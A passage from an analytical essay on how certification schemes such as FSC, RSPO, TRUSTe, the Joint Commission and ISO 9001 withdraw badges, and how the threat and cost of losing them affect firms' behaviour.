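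FSC has continued to block firms, including An Viet Phat Energy in October 2022 for false claims about large volumes of wood pellets. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reports that a programme of checks FSC began in 2024 has led it to block several more certificate holders.

### Russia and Belarus after 2022

FSC's largest exclusion came in 2022, when it removed Russia and Belarus from its system because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not because of how firms managed their forests. Mongabay reports that the world's FSC-certified area has since fallen by 30%.

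This exclusion could not deter bad forestry, because careful firms lost the badge along with careless ones and could not regain it by logging more carefully. But it could show what happens to forests when the badge disappears. If Russian companies had protected certain areas only to keep European customers, they no longer had a commercial reason to do so after 2022, and the more expensive practices would probably stop first.

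No published study seems to have tested this. Russia banned Greenpeace and WWF as "undesirable" organisations in 2023, which removed two of the groups best placed to check. Satellites can still measure forest loss, but it would be hard to separate the effect of losing certification from the effects of fires, sanctions and the war.

More is known about the effect on trade. The certified area fell by 30%, while the number of companies licensed to handle FSC wood rose by 37%. Earthsight suspects that some of these companies are selling Russian and Belarusian timber with false papers, while FSC attributes the growth to demand for its standards. The two figures alone prove little, since many small traders can share the same amount of wood.

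Other evidence makes the suspicion more credible. Earthsight's undercover investigators found traders bringing sanctioned timber into the European Union, and some of the companies involved held FSC certificates. Chemical tests indicated that much of the FSC-certified birch sampled had not grown in the country on its label, and experts thought it most likely came from Russia or Belarus. The exclusion made certified wood scarcer, which increased the reward for faking it. A plywood maker that lost its Russian birch supplier in 2022 had to either buy more expensive birch elsewhere or buy the same wood under another country's name.

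### The vote on tracking volumes

Critics have long asked FSC to record how much certified wood each company buys and sells. Suppose a trader buys 100 cubic metres of certified timber and sells 300 as certified. An auditor who sees only the trader's own papers may not notice the extra 200 if some invoices are missing. If every buyer and seller must enter each sale in one system, the excess will show up. The system would still not detect a trader who sold the 100 certified cubic metres without the logo and used the logo on 100 cubic metres of other wood.

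FSC's members voted on such a system at their General Assembly in Panama in October 2025. A motion needs a majority in each of three chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests. Companies sit in the economic chamber, so the firms that the system would check could veto it, and that chamber had voted down similar proposals before. The British retailer Kingfisher proposed the new version, Motion 30, and WWF seconded it.

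The motion passed, so FSC must now phase in a requirement for certificate holders to use a universal system for controlling volumes (FSC, 2025). According to Robinson, FSC must first assess the costs and the effects on companies, then draw up a plan with a target date of 2030. The motion does not specify whether the system will start with the forests. If it doesn't, a forest manager could still sell more wood as certified than was harvested.

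Earthsight had wanted a firmer commitment, because the version Mongabay saw before the assembly called for another vote in 2028. WWF's Jason Grant defended the slower approach, saying that imposing the change too quickly could break the system. FSC had called volume tracking a critical step and says FSC Trace, its blockchain-based record of transactions, could support it. Before the vote, however, FSC planned to require FSC Trace only in supply chains it considered high-risk.

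FSC's members were less willing to change how it supervises its auditors. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists a proposal to strengthen auditors' expertise, oversight and accountability, but the proposal is not among the 16 that FSC reports as passed. Better records will reveal more suspicious trades, but the certification bodies that act on many of them will still depend on fees from the firms they audit.

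Campaign groups can put pressure on FSC by threatening to leave it. Greenpeace International, one of its early supporters, let its membership lapse in 2018. Earthsight's director, Sam Lawson, told Mongabay that a real threat by WWF to leave would do more than anything else to change FSC, because the scheme depends heavily on the credibility of WWF's panda logo. But Feilberg warned that if buyers came to see FSC's logo as greenwashing, companies might drop certification altogether, and forests that benefit from it would lose its benefits.

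### APRIL's attempt to return

In August 2013, FSC disassociated from Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings (APRIL), one of the world's largest pulp and paper producers. Disassociation is FSC's most severe sanction, and it has been in force against APRIL for more than 13 years. According to Earthsight's *FSC must terminate negotiations with paper giant APRIL*, the decision followed evidence from campaigners that APRIL had destroyed vast areas of natural forest in Indonesia and violated local communities' rights.

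APRIL adopted a stricter forest policy in 2015, including a ban on buying from suppliers that had cleared natural forest after that year. The timing suggests that exclusion may have helped, but campaigners and customers were also pressing the company, and no study separates their influence from FSC's.

In November 2023 APRIL signed an agreement to work toward returning to FSC under its Remedy Framework. A group must repair the harm it has caused to forests and communities, and an independent verifier must confirm the repair, before its companies can apply for certificates. FSC's *Asia Pacific Resources International Holdings Ltd. Group (APRIL)* records that the independent assessor started work in November 2023 and that APRIL had a verifier by June 2024.

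FSC stopped the process in late September 2025, after reports that people connected with Toba Pulp Lestari had attacked members of an indigenous community in North Sumatra. FSC counts the company as part of APRIL's group. FSC (2025) demanded an independent investigation and corrective measures. APRIL (2025) called the decision premature but met the conditions. It submitted the investigators' report in February 2026 and an action plan in March, and FSC accepted both on 3 June.

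The process did not restart, because by then APRIL had changed its rules for buying wood. On 28 May 2026 it announced that it would accept suppliers that had cleared forest before the end of 2020, instead of only those that had stopped by 2015. FSC understood that APRIL also planned to buy from two companies that had reportedly cleared forest after 2020. FSC kept the suspension and said that the 2015 date had been an important reason it had entered talks with APRIL.

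In a letter to Earthsight, APRIL replied that the European Union's deforestation law and FSC's rules both set the cutoff at the end of 2020. The reply is fair about the date, but it does not explain purchases from companies that cleared forest after it. Earthsight wants FSC to halt the process at least until every company linked to APRIL's owner has a deforestation-free supply chain.

The prospect of readmission to the FSC got APRIL to pay for an investigation and change some of its practices within about six months. But it did not stop the company from loosening its wood policy, which affects how much raw material its mills can get. APRIL apparently valued the extra supply more than an earlier return to a scheme it had managed without since 2013.

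FSC also has to decide how long a suspension should last. It suspended the remedy process of another Indonesian producer, Asia Pulp & Paper, in January 2025 and later lifted the suspension. FSC's *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy* explains that communities and others at a forum in Jakarta wanted restoration to move faster. Campaigners told Eco-Business that lifting the suspension was premature and broke FSC's policies. While a company is suspended, FSC has no agreed programme for restoring damaged forests, so a strict suspension can delay help for the people the company harmed.

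The Indonesian government has a stronger sanction. On 19 November 2026 it revoked a forestry permit that APRIL's subsidiary Riau Andalan Pulp and Paper held for 338,536 hectares in Riau province. MET Magazine's *Indonesia Revokes Forestry Licence for APRIL Group's RAPP in Riau* reports that officials alleged repeated peatland fires, unauthorised plantations and damage to protected areas. The land returns to state control. The company must stop all activity there but remains responsible for restoring it.

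## How often are badges actually withdrawn?

FSC's many terminated certificates and Responsible Care's lack of known expulsions do not show how likely a firm is to lose its badge if it breaks the standard, because schemes rarely publish how many firms broke it. In a few cases outsiders have counted violations themselves, which makes rough estimates possible.

### Two associations that expelled members

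The American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA) adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in 1994. Members had until the end of 1995 to put the programme into practice, and in 1996 the association made it a condition of membership. According to a set of AF&PA slides, *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999), the association expelled 15 companies that year, and another 10 resigned, citing the programme as a reason. Over the next three years it suspended four members and ended one membership. The association had about 200 members in 1999, so it lost roughly a tenth of its membership in the first year and almost none afterwards.

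The only reason the slides give for the 15 expulsions is the new condition of membership. Bad forestry is an unlikely reason, because the association had few ways to detect it. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reports that the programme was criticised for lacking independent certification. The association adopted a checking procedure only in 1998, and even then members could decline it or check themselves. Most of the 15 had probably refused to take part or to submit the required yearly report.

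The 12 firms that the chemical distributors' association expelled had likewise refused to be reviewed, whereas firms that did badly in an audit had a year to improve. A distributor would therefore probably lose its membership for refusing an audit, but not for doing badly in one.

It is easy to prove that a firm refused to let auditors in. Expelling a firm for poor results requires a judgement about which results are bad enough, and the firm can dispute it. Still, expulsions for refusal may remove some of the worst firms, because a distributor with leaking drums has more reason to keep auditors out than a careful one. Other firms may just have objected to the cost. The distributors' association kept the names secret, so researchers cannot check which kind of firm it expelled.

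According to AF&PA's own figures, the share of the forest companies' wood that came from trained loggers rose from 34% in 1995 to 61% in 1996 and 80% in 1997. The share of harvested land that they planted or seeded within two years was already 97% in 1995, which left almost no room for improvement, and was still 97% in 1998. The threat of expulsion may have sped up the training, although the departure of 25 companies would also have changed the average.

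### Do schemes that expel attract cleaner firms?

A scheme known for expelling members might also discourage polluters from joining. In a 2003 study that Lenox summarises, he and Nash compared the firms that joined each of four trade associations' programmes with those that stayed out, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members, unlike the others.

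Lenox calls the link to expulsion speculation, which is fair, because the study covers thousands of firms but only four programmes. If two of the programmes expelled members and two attracted cleaner firms, there would be a one in six chance of these being the same two programmes by coincidence.

The programmes also differed in other ways. The American textile makers' code was optional even for members of their association, and the firms that adopted it tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. A clean firm might join such a programme to please its customers, whether or not the programme expelled anyone. An association that expels its dirtiest members also ends up with a cleaner membership, even if it deters no polluters from applying.

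### A privacy seal with two revocations in ten years

TRUSTe sold a seal to websites that met its privacy requirements. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, counted only two revocations in the seal's first ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe received from January 2003 onwards led it to revoke a seal, inspect a site in person or require a site to change its practices.

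Edelman tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. The table shows his results for about half a million of the most visited sites. BBBOnLine was a rival seal with stricter entry requirements.

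| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe's sites still did worse when Edelman allowed for their popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways. The evidence that BBBOnLine's sites did better is weaker. Only three failed, when about seven would have failed at the general rate, and the difference could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with its seal no longer appeared to do better than those without a seal.

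Edelman's yearly membership lists allow a rough estimate of the chance of losing the TRUSTe seal. Between 1998 and 2005, sites held the seal for roughly 9,000 site-years, including about 200 at sites he classed as untrustworthy. Even if both revocations were at untrustworthy sites, such a site had only about a 1% chance of losing the seal each year. If a badge is worth 100 a year to a patient firm, a 1% yearly chance of losing it is enough to make the firm meet a standard that costs up to about 8.

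Some of this laxity was in TRUSTe's rules rather than its enforcement. Its requirements for the seal did not restrict bundled spyware or the number of emails a site could send. But TRUSTe also missed practices that its rules did cover. In 2004 it looked into complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

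TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusions. It said that 12% of applicants, on average, failed to earn the seal, and that every site that succeeded had to change something first. If so, the seal improved some sites at entry, and the number of revocations understates its effect. However, those changes had to last, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 yearly rechecks since 2006, although its website promised them. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, and the FTC's final order of March 2015 bars it from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015). The order gave TRUSTe a legal reason to do the checks it advertised, but no reason to revoke more seals.

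### Hospitals that stayed accredited

Hospital accreditation in the United States is a badge with legal effect. The Joint Commission, a private non-profit organisation, accredits about 80% of American hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, accepts accreditation from an approved body as proof that a hospital meets its safety conditions. A hospital without accreditation can usually ask for a state inspection instead, so it can lose accreditation and still receive Medicare payments.

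State inspectors also visit some accredited hospitals, and their findings provide a count of violators, which other schemes lack. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission rarely revokes accreditation from hospitals that put patients at risk* describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of inspection reports. In 2014 about 350 accredited hospitals were violating Medicare's requirements, and the Joint Commission revoked the accreditation of 1% of violators. About a third of the 350 had further violations between 2014 and 2016.

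KFF Health News' *Despite Safety Violations Linked to Deaths, Psychiatric Hospitals Remain Fully Accredited* summarises the newspaper's similar findings on psychiatric hospitals. In the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, state inspectors found violations serious enough to threaten federal funding at about 16% of the psychiatric hospitals that the Joint Commission oversaw. The commission revoked or denied full accreditation at fewer than 1% of the hospitals it oversaw. Even if all of those it penalised had such violations, fewer than one in 16 hospitals with such violations lost or were denied full accreditation.

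Accreditors often miss serious problems. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, has state inspectors re-examine a sample of accredited facilities. In 2019, 42% of the re-examined hospitals had at least one serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed, compared with 8% of agencies that provide care at home. The hospital figure covers all approved accreditors and may be somewhat too high, because some problems could have arisen after the accreditor's visit.

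Accreditors can also be slow to act on what they find. The Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals' Watchdog Raises Violation Threshold* reports that in 2006 the Joint Commission raised the number of deficiencies a hospital could have before it faced a sanction. More recently, CMS (2026) found that some facilities had kept their accreditation even after the government had identified quality and safety concerns and terminated the facilities from Medicare.

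The Joint Commission maintains that its accreditation saves lives. The American College of Surgeons (2019) reported its objection to a study that had found no measurable difference in outcomes between hospitals it accredits and those that states inspect. The Joint Commission replied that the differences, described in the study as modest, amount to 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions when applied to the more than 3 million patients with the conditions studied. That is about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation were the cause. But hospitals choose who inspects them, and those that choose the Joint Commission may differ in other ways. If accreditation does help, the benefit may come from the inspectors' advice, which hospitals have praised, rather than from fear of losing accreditation.

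CMS has tightened its rules for accreditors, effective June 2027. *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes CMS's original proposal to require accreditors to withdraw accreditation within five business days of learning that Medicare had terminated a facility.

### Why schemes hesitate to withdraw badges

Withdrawing a badge costs the scheme money. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for its seal, so it would have lost a fee each time it revoked one. Some hospital accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they inspect, often just before an inspection. A hospital that fails after buying this advice may stop paying for both the consulting and the accreditation. CMS proposed to ban such consulting in the 12 months before a scheduled reinspection, and its final rule restricts it.

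A certifier funded by fees can still be strict and may survive, but it will find it harder to grow. BBBOnLine charged almost as much as TRUSTe, up to $7,000 a year, and required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. It issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

The inspected firms may also help run the scheme. *WSJ Casts Doubt on Value of TJC Accreditation* reports that 20 of the Joint Commission's 32 board members were executives of health systems it accredits or of their parent organisations. These executives know how hospitals work, but they may be reluctant to approve a penalty that their own hospitals could face.

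Expelling a member also exposes a scheme to the risk of a lawsuit. A trade association consists of competitors, so an expelled firm can accuse the others of conspiring against it. Robert Pitofsky, in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, warned while he chaired the FTC that courts would not accept self-regulation designed to shut out innovative rivals. He added that clear and fair procedures help to prevent such abuses, and that exaggerated readings of antitrust law should not block well-intended schemes. Written rules and good evidence therefore make expulsion less risky. This may be another reason why associations expel firms for refusing audits, since a few letters can document a refusal, whereas a claim that a firm's safety record is too poor may need expert witnesses.

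A scheme also loses its influence over any firm it expels, so it makes sense to keep a bad performer that is improving. It makes less sense to keep hospitals that commit further serious violations. Every firm that keeps its badge after a serious breach gives the others less reason to worry about losing theirs.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, studied audits that the law required of highly polluting plants. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about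 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system, and for the other they made four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
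- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported that a plant met a pollution limit, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors put 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when 59% actually were. The auditors therefore reported at most about one in eight of the plants that exceeded it.

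The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Plants under the new system polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread in readings), and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most.

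The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments had a separate effect. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, an auditor with a higher fee but no repeat checks could keep the extra money and still accept a bribe.

These audits were compulsory, and the regulator could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. The dirtiest plants faced the harshest penalties, so they had good reason to clean up once auditors started reporting truthfully. A firm that could lose only a badge has less reason to clean up and may give up the badge instead. The trial supports the claim that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them, but it doesn't show how firms would respond under a voluntary scheme.

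Gujarat's regulator could likewise strike auditors off for filing false reports. Under the old system, hardly anyone checked their readings, and the threat did not keep them honest.

### When few withdrawals are a good sign

A scheme may rarely withdraw badges because the threat deters violations, as its defenders can argue, or because most violators keep their badges. Suppose that two schemes each have 1,000 members and remove five a year. In the first, ten firms break the standard each year, so a violator has a 50% chance of losing the badge. In the second, 250 firms break it, so the chance is 2%. If the badge is worth 100 a year to a patient firm, the first scheme can enforce a standard that costs the firm up to 82 a year, while the second can enforce one that costs only up to 15.

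AF&PA's early burst of expulsions, followed by very few, fits the defence, since we would expect expulsions to become rare once members believed the threat. But the same pattern would appear if the association had expelled the firms that refused to sign up and then stopped checking whether the remaining members complied. Other evidence could help distinguish an effective threat from lax enforcement.

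| Evidence | If the threat works | If the scheme is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise checks by people the firm does not pay | Few violations | Many violations |
| Firms with a confirmed serious violation | Fix it quickly or lose the badge | Keep the badge and often reoffend |
| Who discovers violations | Mostly the scheme's auditors | Mostly customers, journalists or the state |
| What firms do after a warning | Make expensive repairs | Correct their paperwork |

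Surprise checks would also find few violations of a standard so easy that every firm met it anyway. Outsiders therefore need to know how hard the standard is to meet. For example, a site that sent hundreds of emails a week would have passed a surprise check against TRUSTe's rules.

Almost all the hospitals with known violations kept their Joint Commission accreditation, which suggests the Commission was lax, but about two-thirds of them had no further violations over the next two years. They may have fixed their problems because they feared losing accreditation, or because state inspectors had found the violations and could threaten their Medicare funding.

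Regular re-inspection by the state would help settle such questions, but CMS suspended its follow-up inspections of accredited hospitals during the pandemic and had not resumed them when it published its new rule in June 2026. The rule introduces inspections in which government staff watch the accreditor at work. The accreditor's inspectors may be more careful than usual when they know they are being watched, so these visits could miss the problems that Gujarat's unannounced repeat readings exposed.

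## What happens to a firm that loses its badge?

How well the threat of exclusion works also depends on how much losing the badge would hurt the firm. Researchers have studied this most closely for ISO 9001, the international certificate for quality management. A certified firm has to document its procedures, audit itself and correct what goes wrong, and an outside auditor checks that it does. In the latest worldwide count, now more than ten years old, about 60,000 firms a year lost the certificate, roughly 18% of those due to renew it.

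### Firms that lost a quality certificate

Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho (2016), in *The financial impact of a withdrawn ISO 9001 certificate*, followed 143 Portuguese firms that had lost their certificates. They matched each one with firms that had not, using size and return on assets (profit as a share of everything a firm owns), so that struggling firms were compared with other struggling firms. After the loss, the two groups did not differ significantly in return on assets, profit per euro of sales or sales growth.

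Hernandez-Vivanco and Bernardo (2023), in *Management systems and productive efficiency along the certification life-cycle*, reached a similar result with 918 European and Asian firms from 2010 to 2019. Losing ISO 9001 alone had no significant effect on efficiency (how much a firm produces from its staff and equipment). Losing it together with ISO 14001, the environmental certificate, reduced efficiency, while giving up a workplace safety certificate raised it. Efficiency is a poor measure of lost business, though, because a firm that lost a quarter of its customers and cut its staff to match could look as efficient as before.

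Three other studies report a decline, but all three are weaker evidence. *Why firms lose their ISO 9001 certification* (Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2021) describes two of them. Alič surveyed 291 Slovenian organisations that lost the certificate between 2009 and 2012. Most saw their financial results worsen, and up to 45% closed within those four years. These were years of financial crisis, so many would probably have closed anyway. Sansalvador and Brotons used a financial model to estimate what the certificate was worth to a convenience sample of 13 Spanish companies. They concluded that a company was worth more with the certificate, but they calculated the loss in value rather than observing it.

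The third study, by Kafel and Simon, linked how a firm fared after losing the certificate to its reasons for giving it up. *Decertification from international management standards* (Podrecca, Sartor and Nassimbeni, 2025), a review of research on several such certificates, lists that study both among those that found lower profitability and among those that found higher. Of the 11 studies of performance it covers, six found some decline, three found some improvement and five found no effect on at least one financial measure. Some studies are counted more than once because they covered several certificates or measures.

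### Why voluntary lapses hide the cost

Most firms in this research probably gave up the certificate by choice. Of the 54 articles that Podrecca and colleagues reviewed, 25 mention the burden of keeping a certificate as a reason for leaving, 23 mention a lack of commercial benefit, and only four mention trouble with auditors or the organisations behind the standards. These figures count articles, not firms, but a survey of firms had similar results. *A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (Delfino, Peixinho and colleagues, 2023) covers 27 Portuguese firms that had lost the certificate in 2015. Sixteen said that it cost too much for what it brought, and eight said that they had not met the standard. Firms could give several reasons, so some of those eight may also have wanted to leave.

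A firm that lets its certificate lapse has usually decided that it can manage without it, so its experience is weak evidence about what happens to a firm that loses a certificate it needs. Suppose 100 firms lose a badge. Ninety give it up by choice and save 1 each, while the other ten lose it against their will and forfeit 20 each. The average loss across all 100 is only 1.1, so the harm to the ten would be hard to detect in a study that pooled them. None of these studies estimates the effect of forced withdrawal separately.

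Failing firms can bias the results in the other direction. A company that is running out of money may stop paying for audits and close a year later, making the lost certificate look like the cause of the closure. Alič thought that many of the Slovenian organisations were in trouble before they gave up certification. But the 2021 Portuguese study followed 278 firms that first earned the certificate in 2008, and the 23 that no longer had it in 2011 had performed about as well as comparable firms until then. Twenty-three firms are too few to settle the matter, and Portugal may differ from Slovenia.

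Firms also differ in what they do after they leave. Some keep all the procedures and save only the auditor's fee, while others drop their internal audits and record-keeping. If a firm that dropped them loses business, its customers may be reacting to worse products rather than to the missing certificate. The earlier calculations of the badge's value count only the effect of the missing certificate.

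Nine of the 27 firms in Delfino and colleagues' survey reported some decline after losing the certificate, including five whose exports fell and four with financial problems. When they first sought the certificate, these nine had put even more weight than the rest on winning exports, gaining market share and improving their image. This fits the idea that losing a badge harms a firm if it sought the badge to win customers. However, the sample is tiny, and it excludes any firm that the loss destroyed, because the researchers first telephoned firms to confirm that they were still in business.

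Firms seldom try to get the certificate back. *Recovering a lost ISO 9001 certification* (Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho, 2026) reports that only about 17% of Portuguese firms that lose it later recover it. The study examined 101 firms that recovered it after a year without it and then kept it for three years. Over that period, their profits and sales grew no faster than those of similar firms. These firms presumably expected to gain from returning, so their results are better evidence that the certificate has little value than the results of firms that left because they no longer cared about it.

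### How a palm oil producer lost its customers

IOI, a large Malaysian palm oil company and founding member of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), wanted to keep its badge. RSPO is a certification scheme run by plantation companies, palm oil buyers and environmental groups. In April 2015 the consultancy Aidenvironment complained about three of IOI's Indonesian subsidiaries. The allegations included illegal planting on deep peat, planting on land without a licence and destroying valuable natural areas. RSPO (2016) notified members that its complaints panel had found IOI in breach of two of the scheme's principles. It suspended the whole group's certificates at the start of April 2016.

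RSPO tried to limit the damage to other companies. RSPO's *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification* (2016) explains that IOI could still deliver stocks it had produced before the suspension as certified. It could also apply for a trader's licence, buy certified oil from a competitor, have another competitor refine it and sell the refined oil to its customers. A certified competitor could also hire IOI's refineries. In principle, IOI's customers could keep buying certified oil from it, although IOI would have had to share its profit with its rivals.

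At first IOI seemed unconcerned. Foodservice Footprint's *Opening shots in a palm oil war* quotes a senior manager as saying that IOI would lose only the premium that buyers pay for certified oil, which made up less than 0.5% of its revenue. But Unilever, Kellogg, Mars and KFC's owner, Yum! Brands, then said they were cutting back purchases from it. RepRisk's *IOI Group* (2016) also lists Colgate-Palmolive, Hershey's, Johnson & Johnson, Nestlé and Procter & Gamble among the companies that announced they would stop trading with IOI.

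Most of these buyers explained that the suspension put IOI in breach of their own purchasing policies. The manager had counted only the premium, but these customers required the badge for any purchase. Many food companies had adopted such policies because campaigners had previously embarrassed them over palm oil. IOI could therefore lose several large customers at once after a single RSPO decision, without any of them having to judge what had happened on a plantation in Indonesia.

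A producer that loses its badge loses less than the value of the cancelled orders, because it can sell the oil to other buyers. Suppose a company sells oil for 1,000 a year, including a certification premium of 5, and 200 of this comes from buyers who require the badge. Without the badge, the company loses the premium and has to sell those buyers' oil to others at a 10% discount. It then loses about 25 a year, five times the premium. If other buyers would pay the full ordinary price, it loses only the premium.

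Investors seem to have expected more than a lost premium. IOI's share price fell by about 7% after the suspension. That figure is not adjusted for movements in the stock market or the price of palm oil, which could account for part of the fall. The rating agency Moody's also began a review that could have lowered the company's credit rating. It noted that this was IOI's second suspension in five years, so the first had evidently not been enough to prevent another breach.

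By early May, IOI had told RSPO that every day of delay meant substantial losses for IOI, its suppliers and more than 300 customers. It then sued RSPO in a Swiss court, arguing that the penalty was disproportionate. More than 20 campaign groups responded by asking 100 brands and traders to drop IOI, and Mondelez, the owner of Cadbury, publicly urged IOI to withdraw the case. IOI withdrew it in June and also promised to adopt RSPO's stricter optional standard. Suing had worsened IOI's position with its customers, although fear of lawsuits can make schemes reluctant to punish a member.

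RSPO lifted the suspension in August, after about four months, but not all of IOI's customers returned. In *Palm oil buyers hold off mending ties with Malaysia plantation giant*, Chow (2016) reports that Nestlé, Kellogg, Mars, Hershey, Johnson & Johnson and Reckitt Benckiser had no immediate plans to buy from IOI again. Nestlé first wanted independent experts to confirm improvements on the ground. Procter & Gamble had ended its relationship with IOI, and the trader Cargill kept its own suspension in place.

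IOI's buyers did not return as soon as it recovered its badge, so they cared about more than the badge. This makes the case harder to interpret. Nestlé had examined IOI's plan for reform in May and judged it too weak, so it was responding to the company's conduct as well as its status. Some of the damage therefore came from the attention that the suspension attracted. The slow return of customers helps a scheme deter violations, because a four-month suspension would normally be a mild penalty but becomes a serious one if the largest buyers stay away for longer.

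### When a whole fishery loses its label

The Marine Stewardship Council, whose blue label marks fish from sustainable fisheries, suspended its certificates for north-east Atlantic mackerel in March 2019, after scientists' estimate of the stock had dropped below a precautionary level. The governments that share the stock, including Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and the European Union, could not agree on how to divide the catch, so each set its own quota. Together, these quotas exceeded the total that scientists advised. Even skippers who had kept within their national quotas lost the label.

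Scientists raised their estimate of the stock later that year, but the dispute over quotas continued and the label did not return. By the autumn of 2025 the outlook was much worse, and the scientific body that advises these governments recommended cutting the catch for 2026 by about 70%. In December 2025 Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on a cut of roughly half. The European Union was not part of the agreement, and the agreed catch was still well above the scientific advice.

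No fishing company could have ended the suspension by fishing more carefully, so the loss of the label could not deter bad conduct by individual firms. At most it gave them a reason to lobby their governments. Retailers and fish processors formed a group to press for a deal on quotas, but after more than six years of suspension the governments had not all agreed to one, apparently because their shares of the catch mattered more to them than a label on exported fish.

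The suspension also left buyers with fewer options than IOI's customers had, which made a policy of buying only certified products harder to keep. A food company could replace IOI's palm oil with certified oil from another grower. A supermarket that insisted on the label could not switch to another north-east Atlantic mackerel fleet, because all of those fleets had lost it. It had to find a different fish, import mackerel from another ocean or relax its policy.

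### Broken pledges that nobody withdrew

Companies can also make promises that no scheme could punish them for breaking. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The sample included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The companies reported their progress to CDP, a non-profit that collects such data.

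| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before the final result was due and had not reached it by its last report. Some of these companies had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others had probably seen that they would miss it. Among the companies whose targets disappeared, 63.2% of those that had promised to cut total emissions would have missed the target according to their own figures. If the same share held for all 320 of them, about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short, more than three times the 88 recorded failures. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic is not the main explanation.

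The failures drew almost no attention. The researchers found news coverage of only three of the 88, all at companies that had admitted the failure in their own reports, and no coverage of any disappearance. Of the 78 sustainability reports they found from companies that had failed, only 26 acknowledged it.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties. They measured share prices over three days around the release of the results and checked whether failure led to worse media coverage, lower environmental ratings or more shareholder proposals about the environment. On average, they detected no significant effect on any of these. They also tested whether investors had reacted earlier, as companies fell behind, or had forgiven failures because the targets were demanding or the pandemic had interfered. None of these explanations fitted the data. The one exception was that the rating agency MSCI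 gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

Announcing the targets, however, had brought more favourable media coverage and higher environmental ratings, though not higher share prices. A company that broke its promise therefore kept the benefits of having made it. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. One explanation they offer is that these companies had seen that missing a target had few consequences.

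Two of the three companies that made the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did appear to suffer. Their missed targets were in the headlines, and from the day before the article to ten days after it, their shares did worse than expected by about 5.8% and 4.2% respectively. Both also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Share prices can move that much for unrelated reasons, so two cases prove little, but they raise the possibility that the other companies escaped because nobody heard about their failures. If so, companies that admit a failure are penalized for it, which gives others a reason to keep quiet.

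A public mark against a firm's name might correct this. The UN Global Compact requires its members to publish a yearly progress report, and its website lists those that don't as "non-communicating". Amer (2018), in *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, found that these companies' shares did 1.6% worse than expected over the five trading days around the listing. Some of the fall may reflect other problems at companies too disorganised to file a report. The sanction costs the Compact almost nothing, and it applies to companies that stop reporting, as many did when their emissions targets ended. But a company can avoid it by filing a report, whatever the report contains.

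### Removal from ethical share indices

Share indices provide a cleaner test of how investors react, because a firm's removal from an index is public and has a date. Several index companies publish lists of firms that meet social and environmental criteria, and investment funds use these lists to choose shares. A firm that no longer meets the criteria drops off the list and otherwise carries on as before.

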